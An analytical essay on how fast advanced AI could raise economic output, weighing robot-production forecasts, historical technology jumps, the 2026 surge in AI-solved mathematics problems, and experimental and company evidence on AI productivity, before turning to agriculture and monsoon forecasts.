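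Binder then calculates how fast such an economy could grow, using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. With that year's production methods and no new inventions, a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. It could grow this fast because it would reinvest nearly everything, whereas people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

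He has a good answer to the weak-links objection. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes the freed workers could do that task. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, and a shortage of one licensed trade could hold up a building site in the meantime.

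The one-year doubling also applies to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more of them are scarce. Electricity output would double in about four years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so families might first notice the boom through higher prices for goods such as washing machines.

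### Testing *AI 2027*'s one-year doubling

*AI 2027* also estimates that a robot economy could double in about a year, based on a series of comparisons with wartime factories and car plants. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, provides a way to check several of these comparisons. It assumes that robots suddenly become very useful but that human engineers and managers still run production.

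The wartime comparison is reasonable for a single product. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, or a doubling about every eight months. But the plane makers took workers, steel and factory space from the rest of the economy, so their success shows how fast a country can redirect its industry, not how fast industry as a whole can expand. Progress was slower where there was little industry to convert. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

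Refitting or building factories also takes time. American firms can refit a car plant in six to ten months. New factories take at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, roughly six months after the AI's public release. The fastest refits could barely meet that schedule, and only if every supplier were equally quick.

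Parts are the other main problem. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. If robot makers bought the world's entire current output of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. The story's million a month is 24 times as many. Denain and Rivière think reducer makers could raise output 10–30-fold if demand surged. But even if the surge came at the end of 2027, they expect humanoid production to reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, or 5–10 million if suppliers expand aggressively. In the story, factories are making 12 million a year two years earlier.

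Superhuman managers might do better than that, and Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots. They estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories and 40,000–120,000 workers to run them. Most of those workers would not need advanced skills and could train while the factories were being built. But Denain and Rivière say the two main constraints on humanoid production are the time needed to build the factories and the supply of reducers.

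Binder's tables count the steel, power and machine tools that factories buy from one another, which addresses the objection that a car factory can't make another car factory. They still give a doubling time of about a year. This supports *AI 2027* on how fast a robot economy could grow once it exists, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon that economy would change everyone else's life. If the robot economy begins at 1% of total output and doubles every year, it needs between six and seven years to match the rest of the economy. If it begins at 0.1%, it needs about ten. Converting existing factories would shorten the delay, but some delay would remain between the first useful robots and the composite's tripled output.

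### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the limits will last much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They divided the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention doesn't make organisations and laws adapt faster.

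A review of about 50 programs that predict people's behaviour, for example to judge criminal or insurance risk, found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, although better ones had existed for years. One reason is safety, since complex models are hard to test for every situation they might meet. These examples predate today's AI agents, so they are better evidence of how cautious institutions behave than of what AI can do now.

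According to a later guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", earlier waves of technology have already sped up the parts of work that are easy to speed up, so the parts that AI improves are unlikely to be the bottlenecks. The steps that remain slow are often slow because of rules or the need for many people to agree. American air traffic controllers, for example, still use mid-20th-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious. In competitive fields such as legal services, the gains from faster work may also cancel out, because both sides use AI to produce more paperwork.

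These limits lie outside an AI's design, so improving the design can't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI learns to improve itself, though they concede they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

Binder thinks regulation and slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't. This is persuasive for factories, which can move, but less so for air traffic control, which has no local competitor. He also calls a few years of diffusion a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when AI will arrive. That may be fair over several decades, but a few years is a very long delay for a scene that runs from April to December.

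Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They criticise people who treat bottlenecks as the end of the discussion. If drug trials are slow, the useful question is whether regulators and companies could speed them up without making them less safe.

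Kapoor and colleagues place forecasts of a century's progress in a few years among views that often ignore such obstacles. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists several of them, including the slowness of trials. Both think the limits can change, but Amodei expects AI to find many of the ways around them, while Kapoor and colleagues expect slow, deliberate reform by people and institutions. Which view is right may differ from one limit to the next, since better AI can reduce the number of failed experiments but can't enact new laws.

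### What would separate the two cases

The best evidence on this question would be how long slow steps, such as building a factory, qualifying a new part or winning approval for a product, take as AI improves. If each generation of AI shortened these steps, including some that had not been deregulated, that would support the industrial explosion. If the steps took as long as before while AI kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better case. Growth figures for the next year or two would not settle the question, because Binder expects the first doubling of production to take several years and Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. An ordinary harvest in the year after a powerful system appears would fit both views.

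Investment might give an earlier sign. In an industrial explosion, countries would put far more than a fifth of their output into new capacity, and robot production would keep doubling in a year or less even after passing several million units. Spending on data centres alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because data centres can produce a lot of advice without increasing the output of physical goods. Orders for machine tools, reducers and industrial buildings would be more informative, particularly if robots did much of the work of filling them.

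## How often technology and economic growth have jumped

Orders for machine tools can show a boom only after it has begun. To estimate how likely a sudden boom is, AI Impacts collected historical records of ships, guns, bridges, medicines and other technologies, and counted the jumps. AI Impacts (2015) planned to use the share of technologies that had jumped as a starting estimate for AI, then revise it with evidence about AI itself.

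### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The group measures a jump in years of earlier progress by extending the old trend either as a straight line or as steady percentage growth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once and five that each brought between 10 and 100 years. Another 48 beat the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier records were too short or uneven for Grace to count them as clear cases.

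| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from 13 m to 62.5 m |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size, to about five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message, previously over a week |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same, after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object, from about 1 mile to 25 |
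| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed, to about four times that of the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives compared with TNT |
| Intercontinental missile, 1958 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction, from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero |

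Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Explosives would have needed about another 5,600 years to reach that level if their power had kept doubling every 500 years, or about three million years if it had kept growing linearly.

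Grace lists four possible causes of the jump that came with nuclear weapons. The bomb used a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 money. By the time physicists realised a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so a much smaller bomb would not have worked. Nuclear weapons are therefore a natural example for the missing-insight argument. But they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

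The jump in speed from the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is easier to explain. Planes improved steadily after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' plane had had that range, its top speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years ahead of the liners. By the time planes did have the range, in 1919, they were far faster than any ship, so years of gradual improvement appeared as a single jump in the record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles by watching the speed and range of rockets.

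### What the records measure

Many of these events were more impressive than useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks.

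Grace found that the 16 trends tracking a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged two large jumps each, compared with 0.3 for the other 22. A designer can often break one record by making a product more expensive, less accurate or less comfortable, but that doesn't make it much more valuable.

The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the result can depend on the chosen curve. The ship was about 400 years ahead of its time when measured against a straight line or steady percentage growth. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

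None of the ten events was a jump in harvests, factory output or cures, although the group looked for some. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton from its seeds, may have brought a moderate jump in the amount one person could clean per day. But American cotton production had been growing just as fast before the gin, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. Hybrid maize and factory electrification also took years to spread. Penicillin was much less unpleasant than earlier treatments for syphilis, but American syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely.

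### How the cases were chosen

The researchers did not pick technologies at random. AI Impacts (2019) describes about ninety suggestions, many from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts. The group also offered cash rewards for good examples, and Discover told readers that an ideal entry would include measurements over time.

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large jump. Grace treats this as an upper limit on the share for technology in general, because people asked for examples of sudden jumps will tend to suggest trends that had them. Poor records lower the share, because the researchers could not confirm a jump where they had too little data. Most of the jumps they found came after 1800, which may partly reflect better record-keeping. Grace expected further checking to add or remove one or two clear cases, but not more than three.

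Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The superconductor of 1987, for example, was part of a rapid series of discoveries that raised the record temperature for superconductivity to about 125 kelvin by 1988. Grace called this link between jumps and changes in rate a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, one surprising advance is a reason to expect more soon.

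### Has the world economy ever jumped?

Christiano's test for a fast take-off can be extended to any period of history by asking whether world output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled over a period up to four times as long. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two likely cases. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

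A third period came close to making the list. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then shrunk, so the growth after 1300 was partly a recovery. The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list because economies had already been growing faster for some time before its quickest doublings.

The evidence for the two ancient cases is thin. The group used a Wikipedia table that relies mostly on estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong and has very few dates before 4000 BC. To rule out an earlier doubling, the researchers noted that output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace. But the table would not show a boom and collapse that happened between two of its dates. Even if both cases are real, they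 lasted 1,000 and 6,000 years, so they provide little evidence about whether output could double within one year.

Growth can also become very fast without any break in the curve. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, world output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, a curve that doubles in less time with each doubling and reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a hyperbola to the world's population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Размина се! Но защо краят на света трябваше да дойде в петък* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, notes that the curve followed the real figures surprisingly well until about the early 1990s. A smooth curve can therefore fit the data for decades and then fail, as this one did when population growth slowed, falling below 1% a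 year by 2020.

### The surge in mathematics

A much more recent possible jump involves AI in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

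At the old rate, those 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. This is well over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so the surge was a discontinuity on this measure.

The abilities behind it grew in visible steps, however. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) describes AI at the end of 2025 as better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really solved problems that need creativity. Then in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. A week later, human researchers used the same technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

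The largest step came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly one in eleven. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

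One result in the release looks like a jump by almost any standard. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is the claim that certain points called zeros all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's proof excluded them from a quarter of the strip. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with Claude.

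### A backlog and a threshold

Smooth progress in AI can produce a burst like this. Mathematicians solve the easier problems as they go, so the famous ones still open are those that were too hard for them. An AI slightly weaker than the best mathematicians can solve almost none of these, but once it is slightly stronger than them, it can solve many at once, including some that have been open for decades. The AI's ability need not have jumped, just as planes did not suddenly become faster between 1918 and 1919.

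This explanation fits the evidence better than a single leap. General measures of AI ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose quite steadily over the same period. Older measures were smooth too. In Grace's data, progress in computer chess was so even that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. No laboratory was far ahead of the others either, since Anthropic's proof came only weeks after OpenAI's release.

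Some people saw the surge coming. In an earlier interview, reported in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and solve some high-profile ones. The surge came sooner than that suggests, but it took the form he described. Litt and Santens, who also know the subject well, were less prepared, so a threshold that is foreseeable in principle can still surprise most of a profession.

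The burst was possible partly because an AI can work on a proof without equipment, materials or living things. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* contrasts this with physics, where experiments have to decide between theories that are equally sound on paper. Attempts in mathematics were also cheap enough for OpenAI to afford more than 3,600 failures. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took about three hours of computing worth $100 to $1,000, though the result on the zeros probably took much more.

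It helped that computers can check many of the answers. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that verifies each step. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the Riemann proof one day after its release, although it ran to 17 million lines. Lean can't check whether someone has translated the original question correctly. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes this problem on Left to Solve, a website where volunteers lend their AI agents to open problems. Some agents there produced valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. This is still a smaller obstacle than in farming, where checking a result can mean waiting a season for the harvest.

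The number of solved problems, like the height of the Paris Gun's shells, may also be an impressive record that measures only part of what matters. *Slopocalypse*, a critical blog post, calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding, the real aim of mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but did not doubt that some uses would follow once people understood the ideas. Theorems are free to copy, so any delay in putting them to use would come from the work of understanding and applying them.

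### What a base rate can say about AI

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Grace's trends averaged 0.001 large jumps a year each, or about a 1% chance per trend per decade. Applying this rate to AI requires choosing which cases are similar. An AI test score is more like a product feature, and product features had about seven times as many large jumps per trend as the other measures. World output belongs with the other measures.

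Measuring jumps in years of progress causes another problem. The efficiency of AI training doubles every 4.5 months, so the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump would be roughly a hundred-million-fold improvement. That threshold is far too high for this field. An AI company that made one year's progress overnight would have software about six times as efficient, which could matter enormously but would not count as a jump. The rarity of century-sized jumps is therefore little comfort to someone worried about a sudden change in AI.

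The mathematics surge should not change the estimate much either, because people who expect a sudden take-off and people who expect smooth progress to cross thresholds in particular fields would both predict bursts like it. It is stronger evidence about how much warning people might get. About five months passed between the first prominent result in May and the October release, and many mathematicians were still shocked.

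History gives reason to doubt both that technology never jumps and that jumps are the usual way it advances. It is weaker evidence about the composite scene, which needs jumps in things people value, such as food and health. Only three of Grace's 38 trends tried to measure value after allowing for costs. None of those three jumped, but value is hard to measure, and none of the 38 involved a technology that could take over the research needed for its own improvement.

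## Experiments and company studies of AI at work

In the composite scene, people who receive a powerful AI system soon produce far more. Researchers can measure smaller versions of this effect by giving AI to some workers and not to others, or by following companies that have bought it. Most of the evidence comes from programming, writing and customer support, where finished work is easy to count.

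### Gains on single tasks

One of the best-known studies followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company that gave them an AI assistant. The agents received it at different times, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet. According to economist Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, agents with the assistant resolved 14–15% more problems an hour. Less experienced agents gained 30–35%, while the most skilled gained very little and sometimes did slightly worse work. The assistant could draw on past conversations, which probably taught beginners things that good agents already knew. This wasn't strictly an experiment, because the company decided who got the assistant first.

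In the largest programming trials, Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company gave randomly chosen programmers access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. Nearly 5,000 programmers took part, and those who used Copilot completed 26% more *pull requests*, which are bundles of changes submitted for colleagues to check and merge into the shared code. A smaller share of their test builds succeeded, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error. In an earlier laboratory study, programmers with Copilot wrote a simple web server in 56% less time. The gain may have been larger there because the task was short and the code didn't have to fit into an existing product.

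AI can also make work worse. In a 2023 experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group were 25% faster with GPT-4 on tasks it could do well. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it, apparently because they trusted its confidently worded mistakes.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which 1,174 Argentine adults worked on a business problem with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The assistant raised scores for everyone and closed about three-quarters of the gap between people with more and less education. Most of the gap came back when the participants later worked without it.

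### The programmers who were slower

In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

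The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Most of them used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them very well, which left an assistant little room to help. The sample was also small, so the true slowdown could have been from 2% to 39%.

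METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents, which write and test code on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that the original ten now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out that AI saved no time.

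METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for an experiment.

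### How far the tools have moved

If METR's doubling time of 131 days has held, the length of tasks AI can complete has grown about thirtyfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. The programmers' slowdown in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the AI of late 2026. But they wrongly believed they were faster, which is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

The best current AI systems still fail at most whole projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent did 2.5% of freelance projects at least as well as a human professional when the test came out, and 15.8% with Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

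In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast, a large difference between two models of the same year. But the pilot used a single task whose results a computer can time. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

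*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a less encouraging trial, closer to the factory floor. A company's engineers spent two days on robot-programming tasks, some with an AI agent and some without. The agent didn't help them finish more tasks, work faster or write programs that worked better. This surprised the researchers, because a language model had managed key steps of these tasks in their earlier tests. They thought the engineers' inexperience with agents was a major reason. The agent's disadvantage in code quality and readability shrank from the first day to the second, but its disadvantage in how well the programs worked mostly remained.

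### Companies that adopted coding agents

Company records cover far more people than the trials, but they can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and those who don't. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using coding agents in January 2026. These engineers merged about 24% more pull requests than expected without the agents, based on a comparison with colleagues who never used them. The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April, and it came on top of any benefit from the older AI tools Microsoft had offered for years.

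The gain was larger in weeks of heavier use. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five or more. They may have used agents more in weeks when their tasks suited agents, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had publicly set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which made success more likely than at most firms. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with heavier use. The company came close to doubling its output in April 2026, the tenth month.

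The extra pull requests were larger than before, so the developers did not raise their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Almost all the gain came in newer software. Better models arrived during those ten months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the models' effect from that of practice. Even under these favourable conditions, doubling one measure of output took two months longer than the composite allows between the AI's release and the harvest.

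The number of pull requests is a poor guide to their value, and workers' reports suggest that the two can differ a lot. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for data they could have read in a spreadsheet. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

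### What executives report

Very few of these studies measured a whole firm's results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, how AI had changed their firms in 2025 and what they expected in 2026. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees, spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026.

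Baslandze and colleagues measured the gain in labour productivity in two ways. The *reported* gain is the executive's direct estimate of how much AI raised output per worker. For the *implied* gain, they asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.2%, the implied gain is 1.2%.

The average reported gain in 2025 was 1.8%, and the average implied gain was only 0.6%. Executives expected 3.0% and 1.8% for 2026. At least three-quarters of the firms had an implied gain of zero or less in 2025, so a minority of firms produced the whole average. The gains were also uneven across sectors:

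| Sector | Spent on AI in 2025 | Expected to in 2026 | Implied gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and construction | 48% | 81% | about 0.4% |
| Low-skill services | 55% | 82% | about 0.4% |
| High-skill services | 66% | 91% | about 0.8% |
| Finance | 59% | 82% | about 0.8% |

Farms are missing because the survey covered only non-farm industries, and hospitals are hidden within high-skill services, together with schools, consultants and estate agents.

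Baslandze and colleagues think the implied gain is smaller mainly because better work takes time to raise sales. In each sector, the gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the implied gain they expected for 2026, which would fit a delay of about a year. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who may be mistaken, as METR's programmers were when they believed in a gain that didn't exist. Delay and mistaken belief could each explain part of the difference. Even the implied figure depends on executives' judgement of how much revenue they owe to AI.

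The gains were most closely linked to new products and to reaching customers more effectively, rather than to cutting costs. This points to another weakness of revenue as a measure, since a firm that wins customers from a rival raises its revenue per worker without raising the country's output.

*AI, productivity, and work*, the short version of the study by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, describes AI adoption as widespread but shallow. Firms spend most of the money on subscriptions, services and training, and little on equipment or software built for the firm. Firms that had spent nothing most often said the technology was too immature (42%), their staff lacked training (36%) or they worried about privacy (36%).

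### How many people use AI, and how much

Other surveys from late 2026 also show that many people use AI only lightly. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. The executives' survey gave a higher overall figure, with 59% of firms spending money on AI, partly because it counted even a single subscription and its typical firm was much larger than the average business. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it every day. The large gains at Microsoft came in weeks when engineers used agents almost daily.

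Denmark has better records of what happens to workers afterwards. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Imas summarises the results. At firms that provided a chatbot and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work, 28% used it daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. But two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired, shrank and raised pay no differently from others.

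These records cover pay and hours but not output, so Danish workers may have produced more without earning more. They also end around December 2024, before coding agents became common. The Danish data are good evidence that a popular and apparently time-saving tool can leave pay and working hours almost unchanged for two years, but they can't show what 2026 systems will do.

### Why gains shrink on the way to the accounts

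Suppose an office worker spends ten hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents, and AI halves that time. The figures below are invented. Each row adds an obstacle to those above it, and the first three rows assume the worker fills all the saved time with more of the same work.

| What happens | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| AI halves drafting time | 100% on drafting alone |
| Drafting is only 10 of the 40 hours, so AI saves 5 | 14% |
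| Checking the AI's drafts takes 2 hours | 8% |
| The worker uses only half of the 3 spare hours for extra work | 4% |
| Only a third of the staff use AI | 1.4% |
| Only half of the extra work reaches customers that year | 0.7% |

A tool that doubles the speed of a task therefore adds less than 1% to the firm's output in its first year, about the same as the implied gain in the executives' survey.

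The first loss comes from work that AI doesn't speed up. Imas gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated this effect for Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, the eightfold rise means about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight) under a standard economic formula. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, because some of the new code is probably wordy or barely useful. Other METR staff disagree with the estimate. The company's progress would rise by less than its research output, since it also depends on computing power.

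The second loss is in checking. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. Reviewers coped partly by leaving more of the checking to automatic tools and by approving more changes without comment. Faults and reversals didn't increase, so this may have been a sensible saving, but the count of pull requests would have been the same either way.

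Saved time doesn't always lead to more output either. Workers may spend it on longer breaks, more careful work or tasks of little value, and managers can't plan around a saving they don't know about. In a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, an assistant built on GPT-4 had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well gained about 15%, while weaker ones lost 8–10%, which suggests that advice helps little when an owner can't identify the useful parts or carry them out.

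The last loss shrinks as firms reorganise, for example by hiring more reviewers, changing what they sell or redesigning jobs around AI. These changes take money and staff time before they bring benefits, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

In the worked example, reorganising matters more than improving the AI. If the AI drafted instantly but every other obstacle remained, the firm's gain would rise from 0.7% to only about 2%. If the AI stayed the same but everyone used it, used the time it saved to do more work and got that extra work to customers, the gain would be 8%. A firm can't triple its output by speeding up drafting, because even instant drafting that needed no checking would leave 30 hours of other work and raise output by a third at most.

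Someone who expects a fast take-off could fairly object that these studies only test AI that helps people with parts of their jobs. An AI that did whole jobs without supervision would avoid most of the losses in the table, though people would still have to buy its output. The freelance test comes closest to measuring whether AI can do whole jobs. Its best score has risen about sixfold since the test came out, but agents still fall short of a human professional on more than 80% of projects.

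## Evidence from agriculture

Even an AI that did whole jobs without supervision would have to wait for crops to grow. Most grain farmers get one or two harvests a year from a field, so the composite scene leaves time for one main growing season. By April, most maize growers in the American Midwest have already bought their seed, and winter wheat has been in the ground since the previous autumn. Indian farmers who rely on the summer monsoon have more time to make such choices, because they plant in June and July and harvest from about October.

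| What the harvest depends on | What could change by December | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Choice among varieties already on sale | Breeding a new variety |
| Soil | Amount and timing of fertiliser | Drainage, acidity |
| Weather | Warning of rain and dry spells | Canals and wells |
| Sprays and fertiliser | Where and when to use them | New factories |
| Machinery | Settings on machines the farmer owns | Saving for new machines |
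| Farmer | Planting date, crops, area planted | Trust in the advice |
| Market | When and where to sell | Storage, roads, new buyers |

These are weak links in the bottleneck formula, since good seed doesn't make up for missing rain. Livestock respond faster than crops. A chicken raised for meat is ready in about six weeks, so a farmer could try five feeding plans between April and December. But large poultry companies have been refining their feed for decades and probably have less to gain from advice than a smallholder who has never had any.

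### Monsoon forecasts

AI has reached more farmers through weather forecasts than through almost anything else. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly messages with the chance that continuous monsoon rain would start in their area in each of the coming weeks. Farmers who plant after an early shower can lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long loses growing time.

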